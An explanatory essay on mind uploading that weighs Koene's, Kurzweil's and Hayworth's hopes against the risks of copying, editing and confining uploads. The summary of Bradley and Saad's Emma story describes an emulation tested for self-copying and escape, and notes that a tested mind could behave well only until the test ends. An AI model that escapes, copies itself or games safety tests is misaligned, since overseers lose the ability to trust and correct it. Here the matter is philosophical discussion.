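# Mind uploading as liberation: how Koene, Kurzweil and Rothblatt answer the risks of copying and control

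## What mind uploading is, and why it could mean freedom or exposure

Mind uploading means reproducing a particular person's mind in a computer or other artificial system. Nobody has done this for a person or any other animal. Its advocates include the neuroscientists Randal Koene and Kenneth Hayworth, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt. They expect the resulting mind, called an upload, to be freer and safer than a biological mind because it could keep backups, repair damage, move between machines and improve itself. Critics reply that the same technology would let other people copy, move or alter an upload without its consent.

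### Scanning a brain, or replacing it piece by piece

Most plans start with a brain scan. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the method that many expect to come first. Technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, destroying the brain in the process, and load the result into a computer model of how neurons behave. The prospects for a scan that leaves the brain intact are poor. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford, found that MRI was the only non-invasive candidate even in principle. In living tissue, though, the drift of water molecules blurs any detail finer than about 7.7 micrometres, roughly 150 times the width of the thinnest nerve fibres.

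The alternative is gradual replacement. A microscopic device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, takes over its job and moves on to the next, until no biological neurons remain. People who fear that a scan would merely kill them often find this more comfortable. It is also much harder, since the device has to read a living, changing brain and mesh with it while it works. Anyone who owned such devices could more easily use them to take a brain apart and scan it, so Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that gradual replacement would come first. (Rothblatt's "mindclones", software copies built from a record of someone's words, images and habits, would be a third route that needs no brain scan.)

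Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that an upload would be conscious. If each artificial part behaves exactly like the part it replaces, the person goes on talking and acting as before. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it either vanished when a single neuron was replaced, which seems very unlikely, or faded while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that consciousness stays. The argument assumes that a perfect working copy of each part is possible, and someone who thinks consciousness is essentially biological may accept one of the strange outcomes instead. It also leaves open whether the upload is the same person. Chalmers is unsure enough about this that he would hesitate before a destructive scan. For the risks below, consciousness matters more than identity, because other people can wrong a conscious upload whether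 or not it is the same person they scanned.

### What an emulation needs

Whole brain emulation, a term Koene proposed, is uploading by scanning a brain and running a working model of its circuits. The 2008 roadmap grew out of an Oxford workshop whose participants included Koene, Hayworth and the economist Robin Hanson.

An emulation needs a map of the connections, knowledge of how each part responds, and a model that runs. To make the map, researchers slice a preserved brain into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every fibre from one section to the next. The result is essentially a very large table of how many connections run from each neuron to every other. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that such a table omits the exact strength of a connection, its delay and the electrical properties of the cells. Researchers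 therefore have to guess those values or measure them in a living brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that no method had yet recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once in any species.

They also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's output, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause it. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. When asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably generate a false one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

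Nobody knows how much of the brain's detail an emulation must reproduce. The project depends on there being a scale below which finer detail doesn't matter, as a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip. Most participants in the Oxford workshop put that scale somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists.

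The largest nervous system mapped so far belongs to a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in it; a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. Within days of the map's release in September 2026, hobbyists had connected it to video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations he could inspect did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and that the fly apparently playing a rhythm game had been overtrained on one track and made little use of its visual input. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes an earlier model from the company Eon Systems, which ran 139,255 simulated neurons in a virtual body that walked and groomed itself but could not form a memory. Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulation reproduces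 an animal's brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) trained an artificial network to link a worm's wiring to a fly's body, and got highly realistic walking that had no biological meaning. Researchers have long known the worm's wiring but still cannot emulate the worm, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, which puts a complete map of a mouse brain another 10 to 15 years away.

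### Read, write and copy

If mind uploading worked, the upload would exist as data recording the strength of every connection between neurons and the momentary state of every neuron. Anyone with enough access to the machine could read, change and copy that data, which nobody can do with a living brain. The dispute over uploading is largely about who would have this access. Advocates imagine the upload having it, while critics imagine someone else having it, most obviously the operator, who controls the computer on which the upload runs.

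The Oxford workshop set ethics aside, but Anders Sandberg, one of the roadmap's two authors, later wrote a 2014 paper on the ethics of brain emulation. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes his observations that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation, that its survival depends on hardware it may not control, and that it might never detect an illicit copy. In an earlier talk in New York, reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he gave a similar list that also included loss of privacy and disputes over who owns a brain scan. Four risks follow from these observations.

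Unauthorised copying means duplicating an upload without its consent. A technician could copy the file overnight and sell it. The original would notice nothing, while a second person with the same memories, secrets and passwords would wake on the buyer's machine. Copying also threatens privacy, because whoever can copy a mind can search it. If the scanning company owns the scan, it may be able to make the copy legally. The law has no ready answer to the questions that would follow. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg asked whether a contract binds both copies, and whether each is guilty of what the original did before the copying.

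Editing by others means that someone changes the upload's mind without its consent. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes a case from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which experimenters alter emulations to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most attempts to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. If emulations were easy to copy, an operator could run a thousand such trials and keep only the most productive result. That emulation might well say it was content, but this would be poor evidence of consent if the edit had made it content.

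Confinement or deletion means someone else decides where an upload may go, what it may perceive and whether it continues. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom Chomanski also quotes, imagine the manager of a simulated world resetting it to an earlier save point. An upload living there would lose everything since that point, including friendships. Live Science reports Sandberg's view that destruction followed by restoration from a backup may be only a partial death, less bad than ordinary death. That is more comforting to an upload that chose the risk than to one whose operator chose the date of the backup.

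An upload depends on its operator even when nobody tampers with it. It needs a running computer at every moment, so an operator that triples its fee or goes bankrupt can end a life without malice. Chomanski uses a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis: you are vulnerable to someone when you need a thing in order to flourish, can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. Each condition comes in degrees. An upload that could move to any of ten independent operators would be far less exposed than one whose file runs on a single company's machines, which is partly why Chomanski prefers competing institutions to a central guardian. He compares uploads to small children, although uploads would have adult minds and might always remain dependent.

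Chomanski argues that uploads, unlike airline passengers, cannot consent to putting their lives under other people's control, because they cannot agree to anything before they exist. This seems right for an emulation that a laboratory makes for its own purposes. The argument is weaker in the case the advocates have in mind, where an adult asks for the procedure and, if the upload is the same person, has consented on its behalf. Even then, consenting to one operator on one set of terms does not amount to consenting to every later owner of the file.

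Chomanski nonetheless counts Sandberg among the main proponents of emulation. On the question of whether software can suffer, Sandberg told Live Science, "We have to build these systems." Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favoured developing the technology in the open, with free software, provided the computers running emulations can be kept secure. They thought openness might be the more dangerous course if insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

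### What a copied worker earns

Unlike the risks discussed so far, the economic risk Hanson describes doesn't depend on anyone misusing access. If employers can cheaply copy a skilled upload, he argues, competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running a copy. Sandberg and Bostrom credit him with the first study, in 1994, of what copyable minds would do to an economy, and he expanded the idea in the book *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation.

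In an invented example, clients pay a good programmer $60 an hour. One programmer becomes an upload, which costs $3 an hour to run in hardware, power and space. Making a copy costs $1,000, and a copy works 10,000 hours before it goes out of date, which adds 10 cents an hour. A copy therefore costs $3.10 an hour and earns $60. At that margin, somebody will run a second copy and charge $40, still making $36.90 an hour. Rivals will charge $20, then $5, until the price nears $3.10, below which a copy loses money. Most of the difference goes to clients, or to the owners of the hardware for as long as hardware is scarce. A human programmer who needs $15 an hour to live cannot compete at that price.

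Giving every upload a firm legal right to refuse copying would not help much. If a thousand uploads are equally good at a job and 999 refuse to be copied, the one that agrees can still supply as many workers as there are machines to run them, and the wage falls. The right stops other people from stealing an upload's mind, but it does not prevent cheap competition from copies of someone else. An upload that earns barely enough to pay for its own hardware also has no savings to pay for a move to another operator, so the low wage makes it more dependent on its current one.

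The economist Bryan Caplan thought ems would face something worse than low pay. Hanson read him as claiming that economics predicts total slavery for ems, called the claim "incredible", and reviewed research on slavery to answer it. Caplan replied in 2016 that this overstated his view, and that he expected "a large majority" of ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". Most people would not see ems as human, he argues, so the law would not treat them as human either. Humans would at first control which brains were copied and what circumstances the copies were put in, and they could choose docile brains. He thinks employers normally hold back from coercion partly because they cannot tell what a worker is capable of. Employers of ems could find out by running a few dozen copies under threat of death, then require all the others to match the best result. He does not expect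 this control to loosen later, because kindness would cost more as the em economy grew and ems bred for docility would not rebel.

Hanson's wage argument weakens the motive for enslaving ems. At $3.10 an hour, an owner who pays no wages still has to pay for the hardware, so slavery saves almost nothing on pay. The owner gains extra effort and the power to forbid refusal, but even the extra effort is doubtful. Peter McCluskey, a reader who commented on Caplan's post, pointed out that ems would probably run so much faster than people that an owner who checked on them once a day would be checking every three or four years of their time. That is more like supervising a ship on a long voyage than a field of labourers, and McCluskey doubted that slavery had worked well in such conditions.

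Neither point answers Caplan's claim about selection. An owner who picks a docile mind and copies it a million times has little need for threats or close supervision. Caplan is relaxed about this because he doubts that ems would be conscious, and if they aren't, humans get rich and nobody suffers. But if Chalmers is right about consciousness, the copies could suffer. One can still challenge the premise that humans other than the upload would control the copying from the start.

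## Koene and Carboncopies: full access to one's own mind as a gain

Randal Koene's case for uploading assumes that the upload itself would do the copying and editing. As a student in Delft in 1994, Koene came across a website called the Mind Uploading Home Page, and in 2010 he co-founded the organisation that became the Carboncopies Foundation. Carboncopies wants whole brain emulation as soon as possible, so that people alive today have a better chance of benefiting. It complains that the biology of the brain is "not equipped for back-ups or fundamental improvements". In *Transparency and Trust*, an appeal for donations, the foundation looks forward to a world where consciousness is "no longer bound by biology".

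### Why the pattern matters more than the genes

Koene set out the underlying argument in *Embracing competitive developments* in 2011. Natural selection tuned human brains to spread genes on one planet. People, however, live in the experiences that their minds process, and they care which experiences come next. They therefore have more interest in preserving their patterns of mind, such as their ways of learning and using knowledge, than in preserving a sequence of DNA. Koene concludes that they should try to free those patterns from the brain. He calls the goal a substrate-independent mind, one that can run on more than one kind of hardware, as a program can. He counted six technical routes to it and called whole brain emulation the most conservative, because it re-implements operations that the brain already performs.

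Emulation also provides what Koene calls "full access", meaning access to every operation that underlies a mind. With that access, people could make a small change, see what it did and then try another. Koene would even let them change their reward functions, which determine what a mind finds worth pursuing. But he warns that human intelligence may be so finely balanced that most modifications would endanger survival, and that a mind without fixed drives may become passive or kill itself. To manage these risks, he would have people make changes gradually and tentatively.

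Koene is probably right about what most people care about, but the competitive survival of a pattern is an odd standard for anyone who wants uploads to be free. By that standard, the docile worker in Caplan's forecast does extremely well, because its owner copies it a million times. Koene can reply that people also have "individual interests in specific future experiences", which a life of unchosen labour would not serve. That seems a good reply, but it makes the value of full access depend on who has it.

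### Thriving and survival

In *This Is Mind Uploading and Why Humanity Needs It* (2018), a talk released by Carboncopies, Koene gave two reasons for wanting emulation, which he called thriving and survival. The thriving argument is about the range of possible experience. Biological neurons respond too slowly for anyone to notice an event that lasts a microsecond, although machines react to such events all the time. An implant that takes over part of the brain's work would widen the range somewhat, but biology would still limit the rest, and only a complete replacement would remove that limit.

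In his survival argument, Koene describes present human abilities as an evolutionary niche. Niches disappear, and a species that cannot modify its own mind may end up with a minor role in a society of more capable machines. He therefore thinks that self-modification may become necessary for survival.

This second argument works only if uploads could keep up with machines. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds and founds AI safety organisations, doubted that they could when Koene interviewed him at a Carboncopies workshop in 2019. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports Tallinn's comparison with horses, which nobody could have helped to stay competitive with cars. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work.

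Tallinn also asked what would happen if an upload gained an advantage by giving up part of its humanity. An upload might work faster after removing its capacity for boredom, and faster still after removing its attachment to friends. Its rivals would then have to do the same or lose their work. Competition could therefore destroy the patterns Koene set out to preserve, even if uploads had perfect control over their own code and nobody was edited without consent. The thriving argument avoids this problem, because someone can enjoy perceiving the world at a finer scale without having to outperform a machine.

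### Copies as protection

Koene gave his fullest account of the benefits in Knowing Neurons' *Uploading the Brain* (2018), a podcast in which copying appears mainly as a safety measure. A digital brain could keep backups, so its owner could restore lost function after damage or undo an experiment that went badly, such as adding a sense for magnetic fields or a built-in calculator. People could choose which memories to keep and which to remove, which might help them recover from trauma. They could also turn down pain or fall asleep at will. Koene expects an artificial brain to escape Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, because these affect the biological tissue it replaces. For someone with Alzheimer's, who is already losing memories involuntarily, uploading would be a very large gain in control.

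A backup is a less reliable way to undo an experiment that changes what a person wants. An upload might edit its reward functions so that it no longer minds being alone. Its friends might think the change was a disaster, but the upload would feel fine and see no reason to restore the backup. It could have arranged beforehand for a friend to force the restoration, but the friend would then have the power to edit it against its will.

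Koene also suggests running the same mind on five machines at once, so that the copies can check one another and establish the "unadulterated activity" that should be taking place. He compares this to RAID, which stores data redundantly across several disks so that the data survives if one disk fails, and to aircraft and rockets that send a command through several channels.

A majority vote among the five copies protects very well against random faults. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of going wrong each day, independently of the rest, and that all five receive the same inputs and run in step. A single copy would go wrong about once every hundred days. The vote fails only when at least three copies go wrong on the same day, which would happen about once in 280 years. The vote also exposes some tampering, since an intruder who alters one or two copies makes them disagree with the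 others.

Comparing the copies doesn't catch an operator who controls all five machines, because that operator can make the same change to every copy and they will still agree. Such changes violate the calculation's assumption that faults are independent.

An upload could instead hire five separate operators, so that three would have to conspire to change it unnoticed. But one dishonest operator would be enough to copy it without permission. If each has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking the file, the chance that at least one does is nearly 5 percent. Using several operators protects an upload against editing and deletion but makes theft easier, and the upload has to pay all five for hosting.

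### What happens to a copy nobody agreed to

Koene told the podcast that duplicating a fully electronic brain would be almost trivial, so he has to explain which copy is the original person. He takes his answer from his friend Keith Wiley, a Carboncopies board member who wrote *A Taxonomy and Metaphysics of Mind-Uploading*. On Wiley's view, called branching identity, the copies are separate persons with a common ancestor, as on a family tree, and it is an "unsupportable bias" to pick any one of them as the rightful heir.

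Branching identity has strong consequences for theft. Suppose an upload has told its operator never to copy it, and a technician does so anyway. The copy remembers giving that instruction and has as good a claim to the shared past as the first upload, but it has woken up in the hands of a thief. The thief cannot dismiss it as a mere duplicate. The first upload cannot have it deleted as stolen property either, because that would kill a person who did nothing wrong. Branching identity therefore gives a powerful reason to prevent unauthorised copying, but it also rules out deletion as the obvious remedy afterwards.

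Backups also look less comforting on this view. Restoring a deleted upload from an old backup starts a new branch at the date of the backup, and the person who lived after that date is gone. Sandberg calls this a partial death, but for that person it is a complete one. That matters to anyone who, like Kurzweil, looks to backups for protection against death. It even matters for the five machines running in parallel. It is hard to see that anyone loses much when four copies overrule a fifth that has drifted for a millisecond, but if the fifth has been living a different life for a month, overwriting it looks like killing someone.

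### Who owns the data, and who owns the machine

Discussing rights and privacy on the podcast, Koene called the fear of other people reading or manipulating one's thoughts "a valid concern". He said that anyone who collects data about people, whether brain recordings, video or DNA samples, has to consider ownership, privacy and control, and that the same is true of detailed brain maps and emulations. He names no mechanism here for solving the problem. Data protection suits a stored brain scan, as it does a DNA file, but a running scan needs the protection owed to a person because it can suffer.

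Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, offered a more definite proposal in the same programme. He doubts that anyone can separate a mind from the hardware it runs on, and his worry is about living patients whose brains doctors will soon be able to read and alter. He and a group of 25 experts want to add four "neurorights" to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights:

- mental privacy
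- agency, which he describes as essentially free will
- a mental identity that outsiders cannot break up
- equal access to the technology

They would also regulate mental data as strictly as organ donation, so that nobody could sell it.

For uploads, the right to mental privacy would rule out searching a stolen copy, and the rights to agency and identity would rule out editing by others. A ban on selling mental data would cover the sale of stolen minds, but it would also stop an upload from selling a copy of itself. Hosting is a harder problem because an upload, unlike a transplanted kidney, always needs a computer to run on. The podcast's hosts asked who would own the hardware and software, and who would pay. Their example was Japan's K supercomputer, which cost about $10 million a year to operate. In 2013 it took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network about 1 percent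 the size of a human brain. The right to equal access might oblige a state to help with such a bill, but the other three rights would not oblige anyone to keep the computer running.

Koene has since written about the companies that might host uploads. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) assume that emulation works and that an upload would be a person with a possible claim to human rights. They expect competing "platform operators" to sell better and worse versions, which could differ in technical details. A simulation advances in small time steps, and halving the step typically doubles the computation. Storing each connection with fewer digits saves memory and power. Missing connections in the original map could erase some of a person's memories. Linssen and Koene worry that only the rich would get the best emulations,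 although competition might lower prices, and they want legal and ethical standards with a minimum set of standard tests.

These tests might be the most useful protection in Koene's work, although he and Linssen propose them for measuring quality. An operator that wants to save money could run a mind a little more coarsely and hope it doesn't notice. Regular tests by an outside body could expose that, as well as clumsy editing. A test of memory and skill would probably miss an edit that only made an upload more loyal to its operator. Competition between operators leaves another risk, because an upload that moves to a better company has no easy way to confirm that the old one deleted its file. This problem also affects Chomanski's preference for competing institutions.

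### Dangers from uploads and dangers to them

The foundation has also considered the danger uploads might pose to everyone else. Wiley reports that Koene asked at the 2019 workshop whether emulation would help humanity keep pace with AI or make matters worse, for instance if a lone bad actor uploaded himself and became "a hegemonic god, of sorts". Writing for Carboncopies in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, Wong (2024) replies that there is nothing to fear. Wong argues that a villain who made a hundred copies of himself would not suddenly understand nuclear physics, and that one who sped up his mind would have to stay angry for centuries of his own time and would probably get bored. If he persisted, his power use and hardware purchases would reveal him, unless he was in one of the few very large data centres, which Wong expects people to monitor constantly.

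The point about copies is weak, since a hundred tireless people can divide up a physics course and then a weapons project. The point about detection is stronger, but it relies on other people monitoring the machines that run uploads and intervening when something looks wrong. For an innocent upload, this means surveillance and possible confinement. Wong asks whether uploads threaten humanity but does not discuss who might threaten uploads.

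Koene and his colleagues have addressed the upload's interests elsewhere. Danaylov (2012), in *Randal Koene on the Ethics of Mind Uploading*, interviews him on subjects including legal frameworks, multiple uploads and "intelligence rights". Koene, Wiley and Hayworth sat on a panel at Carboncopies' workshop *Metaphysics and Ethics* (2018). The foundation is also developing a set of guiding principles, its *Ethics Framework*, with help from a journal club on consciousness, and keeps it open for public comment. The framework's summary lists personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight as its four themes. In the framework, Carboncopies also asks who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing, and insists that people answer such questions before the technology matures.

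That summary doesn't treat copying, editing and hosting as separate themes, but all three could fit under its four. Copying raises questions of identity, editing bears on moral status, and hosting belongs with access and oversight. The summary describes only subjects and leaves an operator's specific duties to the full framework.

### Emma

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine what a well-meaning operator might do for the sake of safety. In their story, set in 2080, a non-profit called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is incoherent at first, and technicians adjust her through the equivalent of millions of years of mental processing before she can think clearly. Safety rules then require OpenMind to test her, so it tricks her into believing she has escaped and watches whether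 she copies herself or attacks her enemies. When she chooses badly, OpenMind erases her memory, alters her and tests her again.

OpenMind also resets her whenever her performance drops. She does best at office work when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation. OpenMind gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. Eventually it sells copies of her to the public, with special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

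Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this treatment. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her and makes her suffer. It deceives, brainwashes and spies on her. It exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. Bradley and Saad argue that ordinary safety measures could easily lead to each of these wrongs, though they do not predict that emulations will typically be treated this way or claim that nobody could do better.

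In the story, OpenMind controls many of the abilities Koene counts as benefits. It can use backups to return Emma to a more productive state, selective memory to remove what she has learned about her situation, and control over emotion to attach fear to thoughts it dislikes.

A defender of Koene can fairly object that Emma is not an upload. She is a composite of thousands of people, none of whom survives as her, and in the story uploading an individual is still a distant prospect. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma cannot consent to the process that produces her ability to consent, but this objection, like Chomanski's, is weaker when a patient asks for the scan. The patient's consent does less to answer the objection to the safety tests. A government that fears a lone uploaded villain has a reason to deceive new uploads as OpenMind deceives Emma, because an upload that knows it is being tested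 can behave well until the test is over.

The patient's consent also doesn't deal with failed attempts. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection as an ethical problem, along with the "copy problem" and the question of survival without harm or suffering. Suppose technicians run twenty versions of a patient and keep the best one. The other nineteen may have been conscious, and on the branching view each was as much the patient's successor as the one they kept. A surgical patient accepts a chance of dying, whereas this patient would be accepting that nineteen of his successors will die, some of them perhaps confused or in pain. Storing the failures does not solve the problem. Bradley and Saad point out that backups of Emma reduce wrongful destruction but increase wrongful creation, and that someone still has to ensure that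 nobody wrongfully destroys the backups later.

During this early period the technicians would need full access, since a badly damaged mind cannot be expected to repair its own code. So even in a well-meaning clinic, an upload could not control all access to its mind from the start. Somebody would have to decide when it was fit to take control, and the technicians would have to give up their access and any copies they had kept. Bradley and Saad would delay emulations until people have resolved such problems. Carboncopies also wants answers before the technology matures, but it is trying to speed up its development.

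## Kurzweil and Hayworth: backup copies as protection against death

Ray Kurzweil wants uploading mainly because people die. His father, a conductor, died in 1970 at 58, and Kurzweil kept his letters, recordings and old bills in dozens of boxes. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that loss first drew him to the technology of the near future. He told *Rolling Stone* that a person is "a mind file" and that "we have no backup".

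### The pattern and the stream

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, argues that a person cannot be the matter in his body, because that matter is constantly replaced. The protein filaments that give a neuron its structure have a half-life of about ten minutes, the proteins that power its synapses last about an hour, and the neuron replaces all its molecules within a month. The arrangement persists, as a stream keeps its shape around a rock while the water changes. Kurzweil concludes that he is "principally a pattern that persists in time". On this pattern view of identity, a person survives wherever the pattern continues.

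He overstates the turnover a little, since a neuron keeps most of its DNA for life, but his argument requires only that people survive losing nearly all their atoms. Their survival shows that no particular atoms are necessary, but not that the pattern is enough, because a living brain replaces its matter in place, a few molecules at a time, without ever producing a second copy of the pattern.

### You and You 2

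Kurzweil sees this difficulty and has returned to it for more than twenty years. He gave a full version of his thought experiment in *This is your brain on neural implants* (2012), an extract from his book How to Create a Mind. In it, a group scans your brain while you sleep and builds You 2, who has all your memories and a more durable body. You 2 wakes up pleased, and your friends are content. The group then asks whether it may dispose of the old you. You would probably object. Kurzweil concludes that You 2 is conscious but somebody else.

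Suppose surgeons replace one small part of your brain with a device, much as they already implant devices for Parkinson's disease and deafness. You are still you. They replace more parts over time until none of the originals remain, and a second person never appears. Kurzweil concludes that you have survived, but he admits that you are now "entirely equivalent" to You 2.

In *How Can We Possibly Tell If It's Conscious?* (2002), Kurzweil had drawn the opposite conclusion from that equivalence. If scanning him and destroying the original would kill him, he wrote, then "gradual replacement also means the end of me". The essay was republished in June 2023 as *Who am I + What am I* and kept that sentence. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he returned to the optimistic answer. The philosopher Tyler Bauer, in *The Problem of Smith* (2025), summarises the book as holding that a copy probably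 isn't you but that gradual replacement would preserve you. Bauer objects that both procedures preserve the pattern perfectly, so something other than the pattern must make the difference.

Bauer thinks that this something is a soul. A simpler solution is to define a person as a pattern that continues without interruption and has no competing copy. Kurzweil hinted at this in 2012 when he wrote that the pattern has "stability and continuity". This definition would make his two conclusions consistent, but he would have to give up the claim that a person survives wherever the pattern does.

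The repair also weakens the case for backups. In 2005 Kurzweil expected that "backing ourselves up" would eliminate most causes of death as we know it. But restoring someone from a backup after a fatal accident is the You 2 case with the original already dead. A new body wakes up with the old memories, and the original can no longer dispute that it is the same person. If You 2 isn't you while you are alive, it is hard to see how your death could make him you.

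Gradual merging avoids this because it never leaves an original to discard. The reason Kurzweil gave in 2005 for expecting it was more practical, namely that big technological changes arrive gradually. By 2012 he thought that most human thinking would eventually happen in the cloud. If an accident then destroyed the biological brain, the larger part of the mind would keep running, and the person's loss would be more like an injury than a death. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review of the 2024 book, describes an identity partly stored in the cloud and restored into a newly made body. On the repaired view, it matters a great deal whether the part in the cloud was running at the time or only stored.

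In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass for human in a text conversation by 2029. In 2005 he expected a whole brain to be scanned and run in the late 2030s, and the Singularity, his name for the merger of human and machine intelligence, to arrive around 2045. In 2024 he repeated the 2029 and 2045 dates and predicted that people would connect their brains to the cloud during the 2030s. Nautilus quotes his forecast that people will rebuild their bodies and brains by the 2040s and 2050s. His timetable has slipped for the microscopic robots on which his gradual route depends. In 2005 he expected full-scale nanotechnology in the 2020s, but in 2024 he wrote of it maturing in the 2030s.

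### Who looks after the file

A backup helps only if somebody can still read it. Kurzweil learned this from his own archive, which included punch cards and magnetic tapes from machines of the 1960s and 1970s. To read an old disk, he would have to find the right drive and operating system, and somebody who remembered how they worked. He concluded that no existing or likely standard would keep an archive readable for long, and that its owner has to keep moving it to new formats. "Information lasts only so long as someone cares about it," he wrote, and he applied the rule to mind files as well.

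He takes this to mean that people will decide how long they live. That is plausible for an upload that is running, has money and controls its own file. An upload in storage cannot renew a hosting contract, so someone else has to care enough to renew it.

Every move also gives somebody a chance to steal a copy. Suppose an upload moves every ten years and each move carries a 1 percent chance of theft. Over a thousand years, the chance of at least one theft is about 63 percent.

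In the 2005 book, Kurzweil worries about control by others and asks, "Who is controlling the nanobots?" He warns that a government, an extremist group or one clever individual could slip trillions of undetectable robots into food or water to monitor and even control people's thoughts, and that hackers could take over robots already in the brain. In one of the book's invented dialogues, he says that anyone having a bad time in virtual reality can leave. A character called Molly replies, "Assuming you still have control over the software," and he agrees that this is a concern.

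He answers that defences will improve along with attacks. Computer viruses once looked as if they might destroy the networks they infected, but an almost unregulated industry has kept the damage to a small fraction of the benefit. He expects a much stronger response to attacks that could kill. He also concedes that the battle will never end and that the stakes will be "immeasurably greater" once software runs in people's brains.

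The comparison is fair for an industry but much less reassuring for one person, because engineers often learn of a weakness from its first victims and then protect everyone else. Restoring files, as a company can after an attack, would not let an upload recall a stolen copy of itself.

One of Kurzweil's proposed safeguards would give a new operator power over the body. To stop microscopic robots from multiplying out of control, he favours making them fetch their instructions from a secure central server. He suggests using the same design inside the body, where a tiny computer in each cell would replace the nucleus and obey wireless messages. Such messages could shut down a cancer. Kurzweil worries about an adversary who gets round the server, but the server's rightful owner would have at least as much power over the body.

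Of the four risks, Kurzweil engages most with editing by others. He treats dependence mainly as a maintenance chore. Backups protect against accidental deletion, but not against confinement or an operator who deletes the backups too. He offers least on unauthorised copying, even though You 2 is created when a group scans a sleeping person without permission. Kurzweil asks only who the copy is.

The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, another review of the 2024 book, finds it generally unsuspicious of states and corporations. The review also quotes Kurzweil's principle that people should treat an entity as conscious if there is a plausible chance that it is. That principle would forbid tormenting a stolen copy, but somebody would have to enforce it. The 2005 dialogues mention a "Nonbiological Persons Act" of 2052, and Kurzweil later wrote the foreword to *Virtually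 Human*, in which Rothblatt argues for legal rights of this kind.

### Death as the alternative

Hayworth (2010) wrote *Killed by bad philosophy* to answer people who doubt that an upload would be them, but the essay also contains the best reason to discount the four risks. People who refuse to upload will die, so refusing is not a safe alternative.

He begins with a man who has an aneurysm deep in his brain. A surgeon offers to cool him to 10°C, stop his heart for an hour and repair the aneurysm. All signalling between his neurons would stop, so the man decides that he would be dead and that something like a zombie would wake up in his place. He refuses and dies of the aneurysm. Years later his son concludes that bad philosophy killed him. Surgeons have actually used this operation since the late 1950s, and hundreds of reports describe patients who went on to live high-functioning lives.

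Hayworth infers that a person's identity lies in the wiring that stores memories, skills and habits of perception, and that moment-to-moment awareness is a poor guide to it. A hiker alone in the woods could have a stroke that destroyed his ability to understand speech and might not notice until he got home and his wife spoke to him. If identity lies in the wiring, then preserving and copying the wiring preserves the person.

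The operation supports only part of this. It shows that a mind can stop and restart, which counts against the view that a break in activity is fatal. But the patient wakes up with the same brain, so the operation doesn't show that a mind can move to a computer.

Hayworth defends the move with a story about John, who is about to step into a perfect copying machine. A researcher asks which of the two Johns should get a pin in the arm afterward, and John says it makes no difference. After the copying, the John who is due for the pin is afraid and the other is relieved. Hayworth thinks John was right the first time and that evolution built the later feelings into him. But the feelings look reasonable, since there are two people and only one of them will feel the pin.

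Hayworth proposed storing the brains of people alive in 2010. Technicians would fix the brain with chemicals, fill it with plastic resin and keep it on a shelf, where it would not change for thousands of years. He thought that uploading might revive its owner as soon as 2100. A brain in plastic is safer from copying than a mind file, because someone would first have to scan it in enormous detail. But its owner would have to trust whoever held it for ninety years, and then whoever owned the scanner. Hayworth expects the owner's grandchildren to be grateful, and he may be right, but a bankrupt storage company could also sell the brain to a stranger.

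### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing uploading with a different alternative. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar 2011) starts from John Searle's argument that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them. If Searle is right, an upload has no conscious thoughts, and anyone who destroys his brain to make one has killed himself. Without claiming that Searle is right, Agar argues that a 20 percent chance of it, or less, is enough to make uploading irrational.

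This depends on what the candidate gives up. Agar expects medicine to conquer ageing before anyone can upload, so candidates would be healthy people with perhaps a thousand years ahead of them. Kurzweil predicts the two advances in the same order. If, for illustration, that life is worth 100 units and a failed upload is worth nothing, then with a 20 percent chance of failure, a successful upload must be worth more than 125 units to justify the risk.

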